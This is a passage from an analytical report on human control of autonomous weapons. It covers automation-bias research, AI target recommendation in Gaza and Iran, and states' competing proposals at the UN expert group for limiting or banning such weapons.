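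The second shootdown followed an attempt to give people more control. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but told units to keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a chance to check again before anything fired. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The battery fired, and its missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

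American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the main phase of that war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the Army trusted the system naively and did not prepare its crews to supervise it. Breaking Defense quotes him as writing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead traces the computer malfunction to poor contact between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction.

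These explanations matter for accountability. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline (American Forces Press Service 2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the people who wrote the criteria and designed the training would be at least partly responsible.

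People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding includes the same disaster among his cases of software contributing to an accident. The two accounts may be compatible, because a system can identify an aircraft correctly and still present the result in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

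### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports cannot show how often people accept bad advice, because nobody investigates the cases in which people catch the mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to measure this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether the adviser had already been extensively tested and trained.

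People changed their answers in 23% of cases. This figure includes people who took good advice, so it is not an error rate. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Self-confidence also seems to have mattered. People who got every practice question right later switched in 18% of cases, compared with over 25% for those who got none right and received AI advice.

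The 2022 survey tested members of the public. In May 2025 the researchers and a colleague gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These trials include those in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

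Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they describe as aversion to algorithms. This figure is hard to interpret. The advice was correct in about half the trials, so if the 45% refers to all trials, people declined to switch in about nine out of ten cases where the advice was right. That rate is so high that the count probably includes many trials in which the person's first answer was already correct. The researchers say they cannot fully separate distrust of the system from people's confidence in their own answers.

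The comparison is encouraging for armies, but the cadets differed from the public in more than military training. They took the test three years later, knew more about AI, and were better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, though the researchers say they cannot prove that training explains it. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human or artificial, which is roughly what a commander would want.

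The test was also easier than making decisions in war. No lives depended on the answers, and people judged each aircraft for themselves before they saw the advice, whereas a soldier who approves a machine's choice usually sees that choice first. The design also could not detect another kind of automation bias, in which people miss a danger because the system has not raised an alarm. The rate of uncritical approval in war could therefore be much higher than 8%, even among well-trained officers.

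Better AI does not necessarily remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. Training has limits too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

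### Target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

Armies already use AI to recommend targets. In Gaza, Israeli forces have used Gospel (Habsora) and Lavender, which helps them search large databases of suspected combatants. Such tools fall outside paragraph 25, but they belong on the levels of the ladder where a person chooses from a list or approves a proposal.

Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say that officers had only seconds to decide on a target Lavender had suggested. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote without setting out the evidence, so the footnote does not settle how long officers took.

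Their explanation would also move the problem to an earlier stage, when the threshold for strikes is set. Suppose a commander decides that officers may strike anyone whom the software rates as at least 80% likely to be a fighter. The commander has accepted in advance that up to one in five of the people at that threshold may be civilians. An officer who later reviews a name can add little without other information about the person, whether the review takes a minute or an hour. Although a human formally approves each target, much of the control lies in the threshold, which somebody set beforehand for a whole class of people.

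In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines AI image recognition with other data to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a Bloomberg report from March, write that the system gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. They call such software key to how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short period. Before the war, an American army corps using Maven with a targeting staff of twenty had performed about as well as a unit from the 2003 Iraq war with more than two thousand people.

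Kahn and colleagues do not say how long officers spent on each Iranian target or what they checked. An army could use the time it saves on collecting information to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets. The number of strikes suggests that the United States used at least some of that time to attack more targets. Twenty people cannot check as much by hand as two thousand, so their work depends more on the software being right.

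*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, refers to reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran. Such a link does not show whether the software, the officers or the orders were at fault. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves, an officer who follows them is not showing automation bias. The people who wrote the procedures made the mistake, and training officers better would not correct it.

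### Control before launch or during the attack

People who approve targets one by one may exercise little control, and people who set strict limits in advance can perhaps exercise more. According to Varella, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany were among those who said at the online consultation in May 2025 that IHL does not always require direct control while a weapon selects and attacks its target.

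Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. Australia counted design, testing and the setting of parameters as ways to control a weapon's effects. In France's account, which was the fullest, people would exercise control when they develop and program the system, and again when they define its mission, with limits on time, space and objectives. The operator would need to be able to monitor the system's reliability during deployment, and some situations would call for more direct control, such as switching the weapon off when feasible. Russia also listed limits and deactivation among the possible forms of control.

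Human Rights Watch (2025) told the same meeting that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It accepted that absolute control is unnecessary. It argued mainly from proportionality, since the military advantage of an attack and the expected harm to civilians can both change quickly. A commander who approves the destruction of a radar at noon, when the streets around it are empty, has not considered the people who may be there at three. Human Rights Watch (2018) had similarly argued that nobody can program a machine in advance to respond properly to every complex situation it may face.

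It also did not consider an off switch sufficient, because its value depends on how much time the operator has to use it. The Patriot crew had a minute to act, and they fired. An operator also needs a working link to the weapon, which an enemy may jam, and some reason to suspect something has gone wrong.

The governments that accept earlier control can reply that armies already use weapons they cannot call back, such as artillery shells, whose crews have to rely on what they knew before firing. But a shell lands within minutes where the crew aimed it, while a Harpy may strike hours later at a place its users did not choose. The comparison therefore supports short missions against well-understood targets much better than long searches.

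The disagreement also depends on when an attack begins. If it begins when the officer launches the Harpy, a careful decision at launch is a decision at the time of attack, and Human Rights Watch and France may largely agree about a mission of a few minutes. If it begins when the drone commits to a particular radar, nobody makes a decision at the time of attack. Moyes's argument about the size of an attack applies here, because a government that counts six hours of searching and several strikes as one attack can claim that a single decision at launch was timely, even if the officer knew almost nothing about the later targets.

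Other participants took positions in between. Austria said people need control during both development and engagement. It also said indirect control is a different quality of control that does not have to come before the attack. The ICRC held that people must control a weapon's effects, through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, but do not need direct physical control of the weapon at all times. By that standard, an officer who sends a drone to an area with no civilians could have better control than one who approves fifty strikes in an hour from a screen.

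Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would keep to such areas. It recalled that supporters of cluster munitions used to say armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but that once states had the weapons, they repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This is a reason to distrust informal assurances about where armies will use a weapon. It is less persuasive against limits built into the weapon, such as a boundary it cannot cross or a timer that ends its search, provided that its users cannot simply change the settings.

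## Limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes

Nobody steers a Harpy in flight, but the people who launch it can decide a good deal about what it might hit, because they choose where it searches, for how long and for which types of radar. Specialists call this control over effects, meaning that people can foresee and limit what an attack does even if nobody directs the weapon during it.

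According to a machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC said in the last week of the expert group's talks that this standard is not new, because IHL already requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit their weapons' effects.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS turned the idea into a ban on using autonomous weapons if the users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". The test would therefore depend on the mission as well as the weapon, so a Harpy could meet it over an empty strait but not over a busy port.

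### The weapon, its surroundings and its users

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), offers a useful way to sort these limits. It concludes that users need "reasonable certainty" about an attack's effects, and that this requires a combination of measures.

Some measures restrict the weapon by limiting its task, its types of target, and where and how long it operates, by reducing the size of the explosion, and by making sure that it shuts down safely if something goes wrong. Others control the surroundings by limiting the weapon's use to places without civilians, or by keeping civilians out while it operates, as the CCW's rules on fenced and monitored minefields already require for some mines. The study's remaining measures let users supervise the weapon and step in when necessary.

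One kind of measure can make up for a weakness in another. The crew of a Phalanx have almost no time to step in, but their gun fires only at things flying towards the ship, and these are seldom civilian. A Harpy far beyond the horizon may have no supervisor, so its users have to rely on its settings and on what they know about the area. Boulanin and colleagues also point out that none of these measures depends on a particular technology, so rules based on them could apply to weapons not yet built.

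Controlling the surroundings is probably the hardest of these in practice. An army can close a strip of border for a month, but it can rarely keep civilians out of a town while the front line is moving through it. The ICRC (2022) nevertheless recommended limiting the situations in which armies use autonomous weapons, for example to those where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The December 2025 draft called for a defined perimeter but did not require the area inside to be empty.

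### The measures in the December draft

The draft listed five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. The table applies them to an imaginary drone that hunts tanks.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it might mean for the drone | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and regard for ethics | A commander decides whether the mission is lawful and answers for it | The adopted report left out ethical considerations |
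| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Tanks only, for one hour, in one valley, with two strikes at most | The chair's text in the last week kept the first three limits but not the number of engagements |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself | The drone cannot add trucks to its list of targets | A measure on mission parameters survived as paragraph 36(d) |
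| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | An operator can call the drone off, or a timer ends its flight | The chair's text in the last week still included it, but the United States and China wanted to qualify it |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The drone stays inside a mapped boundary and ignores civilian vehicles | The restriction to military objects had gone from the draft by August |

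According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the adopted report in September, he said it required control and human judgement and included "relevant measures", but he did not list them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

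Under an earlier rolling text, states were to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The December draft omitted this, and Human Rights Watch complained. The draft report of July 2026 restored the four requirements in a paragraph on how the weapons operate, but negotiators removed them again in the last round of talks. Their removal affects all the other limits, because an officer who does not know how often a drone mistakes a lorry for a tank cannot tell how small an area or how short a search would be safe. According to the chair, the adopted report still requires that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

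The chain of command was less disputed. The United States said the IHL rules on attacks always require three measures: a chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, including civilian deaths, and steps to limit harm to civilians. China objected that "responsible" was subjective but said it was willing to be flexible.

States disagreed more about what the machine may change during a mission. The chair's text in the last week barred substantial changes to the mission unless a human made or authorised them. Belgium pointed out that this could be any human, even a manufacturer's employee approving a change the weapon had proposed, and wanted it to be someone operating the system. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a system might lawfully update itself within limits that people had set. Under Israel's wording, a drone that found no tanks in its valley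 could move to the next valley by itself, as long as the attack there turned out to be lawful. But a commander is supposed to assess whether an attack would be lawful before sending a drone into a new valley.

The United States said it had practical and legal problems with this measure too, but some version of it survived. Hours before the group adopted its report, Turkey said for the record that it read paragraph 36(d) as still allowing a weapon to perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation" (United Nations transcript, 4 September). Navigation is fairly harmless, since a drone that flies around a storm is still looking for the same targets. Self-protection could mean dodging a missile, but it could also mean firing at whoever launched it. A commander who authorised return fire would in effect add a new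 class of targets that includes people.

The December draft let states choose between a weapon that people can switch off and one that destroys or disables itself. The second option may be more dependable for a long search, since a timer still works when an enemy has jammed the radio link. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon may be able to abort by itself.

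The United States objected to the words "in a timely manner", arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limits on weapons. Borrowing from the CCW's amended protocol on mines, it proposed that people should deactivate a weapon, to the extent feasible, once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". That would cover a drone still circling after a ceasefire, but would do little about one that has searched for a radar for six hours and could still find it, because its purpose is the same even if the streets below have filled with people. To address such delays, which worried Ireland, the United States suggested a separate measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack to the extent feasible.

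### An invented example

A simple calculation shows why limits on area and time can matter as much as good sensors. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an army sends a drone to hunt tanks in a valley where there are also civilian vehicles. Some are there when the search begins and others drive in later. Each time the drone examines a civilian vehicle, there is a small chance, the false-match rate, that it will take the vehicle for a tank. Then:

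Expected wrong matches = (density × area + arrivals per hour × hours) × false-match rate

On a long mission, the drone searches 50 square kilometres for four hours. There are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, another 20 arrive every hour, and the false-match rate is 0.5%.

(2 × 50 + 20 × 4) × 0.005 = 180 × 0.005 = 0.9

The army should therefore expect, on average, nearly one wrong match per mission. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 59%.

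On a short mission, the same drone searches five square kilometres for half an hour, in a quieter area where two vehicles arrive per hour.

(2 × 5 + 2 × 0.5) × 0.005 = 11 × 0.005 = 0.055

That is about one wrong match in every eighteen missions. The expected number has fallen by a factor of sixteen without any change to the drone's software.

Neither limit helps much on its own. If the army reduced only the area, to five square kilometres, and traffic stayed the same, it should still expect 0.45 wrong matches, because vehicles would keep arriving for four hours. If it reduced only the time, to half an hour, it should expect 0.55. This is a reason to doubt China's proposal to keep the reference to types of target but drop scale, duration and geographical scope. China argued, correctly, that different battles call for different ways of complying with IHL, but an army that relied only on better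 target recognition to make the long mission as safe as the short one would have to cut its false-match rate from one in 200 to about one in 3,300.

The calculation also suggests that a cap on strikes mainly protects against errors in the other numbers. Suppose there are no tanks in the valley, so every strike is a mistake. On the long mission, a cap of two strikes would reduce the expected number of wrong strikes only from 0.9 to about 0.82, because three or more wrong matches are rare. But if the army has badly misjudged the drone and the real false-match rate is 10%, the drone would make 18 wrong matches, and the cap would stop it after two. The cap also has a military disadvantage, because in a valley full of tanks the drone would have to stop after destroying two.

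Norway supported the cap for a similar reason, arguing that limiting the number of engagements before somebody has to authorise more is a practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with its commander's intent. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered the point, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. Nigeria and the ICRC also asked the chair to restore the cap, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. With only the broader phrase, a government can say it has limited the scale of an operation without setting a maximum number of strikes.

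The effect of a cap on strikes also depends on whether it applies to each drone or to the whole attack. A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so a limit of one strike per drone would not restrict an army that launches thirty. The ICRC (2026) fears that swarms could erode the limits IHL already sets, as could a trend towards looser restrictions on where armies use such weapons and what they target.

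The formula leaves out several things that could make a real mission more dangerous, probably the most important being that errors tend to cluster. If the software mistakes one model of milk tanker for a tank, it may be right about every vehicle for weeks and then wrongly match a whole convoy of milk tankers. An average of 0.9 wrong matches per mission could come from nineteen missions with none and one with eighteen. A commander who looked only at the average would not see that a single mission could go so badly wrong.

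An enemy will also try to deceive the drone. It might build decoys to waste the army's weapons, or place decoys among houses to draw strikes there. It might also disguise its tanks as civilian lorries, and the army might then loosen the target profile to include them. In either case, a false-match rate measured on a test range would no longer be a good guide to the rate in combat.

The formula also assumes that the drone examines each vehicle once, but a drone that circles for four hours may examine the same lorry many times. The formula counts only mistaken matches. A strike on a real tank can still kill people in the house next to it, so the commander has to consider proportionality separately.

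### Military objectives by nature

A perfect sensor would not solve every problem of this kind, because an object's legal status can change. Under IHL, an object can be a lawful target (a "military objective") because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature, since its function is military wherever it is. A hill that gives control of a road may be one by location. An object can also be one by purpose if an army plans to use it, or by use if the army is already using it.

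The borrowed bus in the ICRC's working paper belongs in the last group. Suppose an officer learns at eight in the morning that the bus is full of troops and launches a drone to find it. By nine the soldiers have got off and the bus is back on its normal route. The drone finds the right bus and destroys it. This would not count as a false match in the formula, because the sensor identified the bus correctly. The mistake was to give the drone an hour to act on a fact that could change in minutes.

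The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because their status is less likely to change. A Phalanx firing at missiles and a Harpy searching for military radars could both meet this restriction, so it would not outlaw the best-known weapons already in service. The restriction applies to objects, and the ICRC proposes a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

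The ICRC says that earlier rolling texts contained this restriction, and cites the December 2025 draft as an example. But that draft says "military objects", without "by nature". This is looser than the ICRC's phrase, and a government could have argued that a bus full of soldiers was a military object while they were on board. This wording was also gone by August 2026, when the ICRC proposed a new sub-paragraph containing "by nature". It repeated the request during the last week of talks. The United States instead proposed that measures should direct a weapon's effects "against military objectives", which would include the bus while it carried troops.

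The restriction would not remove every risk. A tank crew may be trying to surrender, and a warship may be in a harbour beside a ferry. It would also affect some armies more than others. An army fighting another state's armoured brigades would still have plenty of targets, but one fighting an armed group that travels in ordinary pickup trucks could hardly use autonomous weapons against it. This is a real military disadvantage, though it arises in the situations where a sensor would have the most trouble telling fighters from civilians.

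### A minimum without numbers

None of these measures sets a number. As the ICRC told the expert group, the draft contained no precise limit on how large an area an autonomous weapon may search or for how long. This is partly reasonable, because one figure could not suit every place. In the invented example, five square kilometres was a fairly safe limit for a valley with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre. In a city with a thousand per square kilometre, the same drone and limit would produce about 25 wrong matches.

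The ICRC saw the lack of thresholds as a reason to make the measures compulsory. It said that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details will vary, and that they reflect what armed forces already do with existing weapons. Some were already weak, since the draft required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects or deactivate it, not that they do so. The ICRC considered this a minimum, and feared that the measures would become meaningless if states weakened them further or treated them as optional.

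Canada disagreed, saying that the measures should depend on context, that IHL does not already require each of them, and that a state need not apply them all at once. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Israel called them practical tools for complying with IHL and asked for the words "where appropriate". Pakistan replied that the list was not a menu from which states could choose whatever was convenient. Norway, which also wanted robust measures, praised the chair's opening sentence because it made them neither mandatory nor optional (United Nations transcript).

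For the tank-hunting drone, the difference could be small. Under the ICRC's position, the drone's commander would always have to set a time limit, but it could be long. Under Canada's, the commander could omit one if other measures were enough, for example if the army had cleared the valley of civilians and the drone could not leave it. Canada's approach avoids requiring a limit that adds nothing, but it also makes it easier for a commander to leave out a limit because it is inconvenient and say afterwards that the context did not require it.

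The ICRC's version would be easier to comply with than its opponents' objections suggest. A government could set a limit of one month and an entire province and say that it had restricted both time and area. Someone would still have to choose the limits and be ready to defend them, but they would need to be much tighter to protect anyone travelling through the area.

The United States took a position between the two, but on one point it asked for more than the ICRC did. It objected that the word "can" was too weak, because IHL requires attackers to actually limit a weapon's effects as far as the rules on attacks demand, not merely to be able to. But it wanted to tie this duty to the civilian harm expected from an attack, and it treated duration and area only as examples of possible limits. An officer could then satisfy the rule with a long search over a wide area if he reasonably expected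 little harm to civilians.

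## Where each group of states would draw the ban

Limits on targets, area and time apply to weapons that stay legal. Governments also disagree about which autonomous weapons to ban outright, and several of the most detailed proposals date from 2022 and 2023. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records the options that delegations had raised, which ranged from binding treaties, through an option that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL", to the view that states needed no further legal measures.

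Governments that favour a narrow ban have drawn it in two ways. China and a group of European states would ban weapons that escape human control. The United States and several allies would ban weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully, though in their view international humanitarian law already bans these. The ICRC and some of the states that want a treaty would go further and also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

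### China's five characteristics

In April 2018 China announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The two announcements were compatible, since the Chinese delegation told campaigners who asked that it supported a ban on use but not on development or production, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018).

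China had also submitted a position paper a few days earlier. As Lawfare, a website on law and security, observed, the paper did not call for a ban, and it described autonomous weapons very narrowly. China repeated the description four years later in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which gives five characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a large enough payload to kill
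- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task"
- no way to end the operation once it has started
- indiscriminate killing, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets"
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

In 2018 China used the list to define lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon without these features did not count as one. In 2022 China used the list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states would ban, and added a category of "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate.

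The paper is not entirely clear about whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. One paragraph introduces them with the words "include but not limited to", while the next proposes a legal instrument against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Since the second paragraph contains the proposal, a weapon that lacked even one characteristic would seem to fall outside the ban. If a weapon must have every characteristic listed, adding more, as "not limited to" allows, would make the ban cover fewer weapons.

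A manufacturer could therefore take a weapon out of the unacceptable category by fitting a receiver that lets someone switch it off, which would at least make the weapon safer. But the weapon would also escape the ban if the manufacturer left out the receiver and instead stopped the software from learning after launch.

The fourth characteristic probably narrows the proposal most. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is indiscriminate, and IHL already forbids the use of such weapons, so China would ban only weapons that no army may lawfully use today. A new treaty could still go further than existing law by forbidding states to build them. In 2018 China limited its proposed ban to use. Its 2022 paper does not repeat that limit, but it does not mention a ban on production either, and it calls only for "self-restraint" in research and development.

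China describes acceptable weapons as always under human control, compliant with IHL, and possible for people to suspend at any time. Some weapons would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's criteria. For example, a Harpy that its users cannot call back would not be acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it would not be unacceptable either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn during flight. China did not explain what rules should apply to such weapons.

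China would also leave most of the regulation of acceptable weapons to individual governments, which would choose measures to suit their "own national situation". It suggested that the expert group distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons against people from weapons against equipment, but it did not propose stricter rules for any of these categories.

### France's "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons

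In 2018 France, like the United States and Russia, rejected negotiating any new law on fully autonomous weapons, but by 2022 it had joined a proposal to outlaw some of them. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden asked states in their *Working paper* (2022) to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The expert group's report for that year also lists Italy as a sponsor. These governments would have promised not to develop, produce, acquire or use such weapons, whereas China in 2018 supported banning only their use.

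France and Germany described their approach as prohibiting "fully" autonomous weapons and regulating "partially" autonomous ones, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3* (2022). In the European proposal, the difference seems to depend on whether people set the terms of the mission. The Harpy would presumably count as partially autonomous, because the officers who launch it set those terms and answer to their superiors for the launch. Many people would call it fully autonomous because nobody steers it to its target, so the proposal's terms can mislead.

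The word "completely" makes the ban very narrow, particularly since France counts programming and mission planning as forms of control. The word "and" may narrow it further. Taken literally, it limits the ban to weapons outside both human control and the chain of command, so a weapon that an officer had properly ordered into action would not be banned even if nobody could influence it afterwards. The ban might cover a weapon that starts attacks nobody has ordered, or one that keeps choosing its own missions after the unit that launched it has ceased to exist.

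The seven governments did not regard even this as new law. Under their text, states would recognise that weapons incapable of lawful use are "de facto prohibited", and "therefore" that weapons completely outside human control are unlawful. This inference skips a step, because a weapon nobody controls might still hit only lawful targets, such as tanks, through luck or good programming. The missing step is presumably that IHL requires people to make the judgements on distinction and proportionality, so an attack in which nobody made them would be unlawful whatever it hit.

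The rules for partially autonomous weapons are much more demanding than the ban. States would develop or use such a weapon only under certain conditions. Commanders would need sufficient assurance that it would behave foreseeably, and would have to set limits on its targets, area and time. A human would have to approve any substantial change to the mission, and operators would need to be able to switch the weapon off when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". The conditions also include testing, legal reviews, training, investigations of suspected violations and prosecution of those responsible for serious ones.

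The European proposal would allow some weapons only under certain conditions, which means forbidding their use when those conditions are not met. If the conditions were precise and binding, the proposal could forbid a good deal that its ban does not cover. A Harpy with no time limit, for example, would violate the conditions even though it falls well outside the ban. But the key condition is "appropriate" human control, which leaves much to each government's judgement, and an army could say that giving a particular drone an off switch was not technically feasible.

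The sponsors also left the legal form open, calling the result a "normative and operational framework". France told the expert group in 2022 that states could adopt a code of conduct that year and implement it through national policies. It also supported a separate US-led proposal that created no new prohibition.

### A ban drawn from existing law

That proposal became the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), dated 13 March, which the United States submitted together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Its first article begins by restating the rule against weapons incapable of lawful use, which the expert group had agreed in 2019. It then lists three things that states must not design an autonomous weapon to do:

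- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians
- carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive harm to civilians
- carry out attacks that would not be the responsibility of its commanders and operators

The first two describe weapons that hardly any government would admit to wanting. The word "invariably" makes the ban especially lenient, since it would not cover a drone that caused excessive harm on nine missions out of ten. A commander who launched the drone expecting excessive harm would still break the law, a rule the articles repeat, but the drone itself would remain legal.

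The third item, which covers weapons whose attacks are nobody's responsibility, resembles the European ban, because nobody in command would seem to be responsible for an attack that a machine started without orders. It is hard to see what else the item would ban, because the same governments hold that people are always responsible for the weapons they use, and on that view there should be no such weapons.

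Another paragraph of the same article may prohibit more weapons than the list does. It allows states to develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control their effects, as distinction and proportionality require, "in the circumstances of their use". A weapon that changed its own behaviour in flight could fail this test even if it had never harmed a civilian. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS used very similar words in its draft ban on weapons with unpredictable effects.

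Most of the other articles advise commanders on how to apply IHL. Under these articles, commanders should consider how many civilians will be in the area during the mission, how well the weapon recognises targets, and whether changing the time or place of the attack would reduce the danger. Article 5 adds that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution if it would put civilians at less risk than the alternatives. The last article states that the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation".

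Stop Killer Robots welcomed the proposal's suggestions on automation bias and on limits to the duration and scale of force, but objected that the sponsors were still avoiding new binding rules. The State Department argued in Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (March 2023) that governments that wanted a treaty should support the allies' proposal anyway, even if only "as an intermediate step", because states first had to clarify how existing law applied.

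Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined the proposal's sponsors by the time the group resubmitted it in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Czechia joined in 2025, bringing the number of sponsors to eleven.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC has recommended for some years that states prohibit two types of autonomous weapon and strictly regulate all the others. One type is unpredictable weapons. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to keep the draft paragraph that forbids using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC is close to the United States and its allies on what such a rule should contain, but they disagree much more about whether it should be part of a binding treaty.

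The ICRC's other prohibition makes its proposal broad. It would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and of those with a target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the CCW's amended protocol on mines. The prohibition would apply "in all circumstances", so a government could not avoid the ban by fencing off the area or showing that its software rarely made mistakes.

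The wording covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so a drone bought to hunt tanks would become illegal if an army loaded it with a profile of a walking soldier. The second phrase would probably also cover a drone that homes in on a particular mobile phone, since the phone matters only because of the person carrying it. Motorcycles are a harder case because the profile represents a vehicle, but on many battlefields the rider is the real target and is unlikely to survive the strike. Tanks also have people in them, but the ICRC accepts attacks on tanks because they are military objectives by nature.

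The difficulty of recognising a wounded or surrendering soldier is only one of the ICRC's reasons for this ban. If armies developed autonomous weapons against people, police forces might want them too, even though human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. The ICRC wants to ban development as well because these risks arise from the weapons' existence as much as from their use in war.

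Austria, Ireland and many Latin American states take broadly the same position, though not all of them have used the ICRC's wording. Many of them worked together on Argentina's *Working paper* (2022), which had 23 sponsors. Eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a complete draft protocol the same year, and Chile and Mexico put forward elements of their own. Pakistan proposed a legal instrument in 2023 and again in 2024.

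Many governments in this camp would also ban any autonomous weapon without meaningful human control. That ban could be wider or narrower than the ICRC's, depending on how that control is defined. Human Rights Watch argues that meaningful control requires a decision at the time of attack, and under that definition the Harpy would be banned. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose letting the level of control vary with the mission, which might allow a Harpy to be used over an empty sea. The ICRC's ban on targeting people is easier to apply because it depends only on what the weapon is designed to target.

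### The proposals applied to five weapons

The table applies the proposals to five weapons. The answers are interpretations of the wording, and governments could contest some of them. "No" means that the proposal would not ban the weapon, though other limits might still apply to its use.

| Weapon | China (2022) | France, Germany and others (2022) | United States and allies (2023) | ICRC (2026) |
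|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode | No | No | No | No |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | No | No | No, but some uses would be unlawful | No, if people can anticipate and limit its effects |
| Drone that guides itself after an operator picks the target | No | No | No | No |
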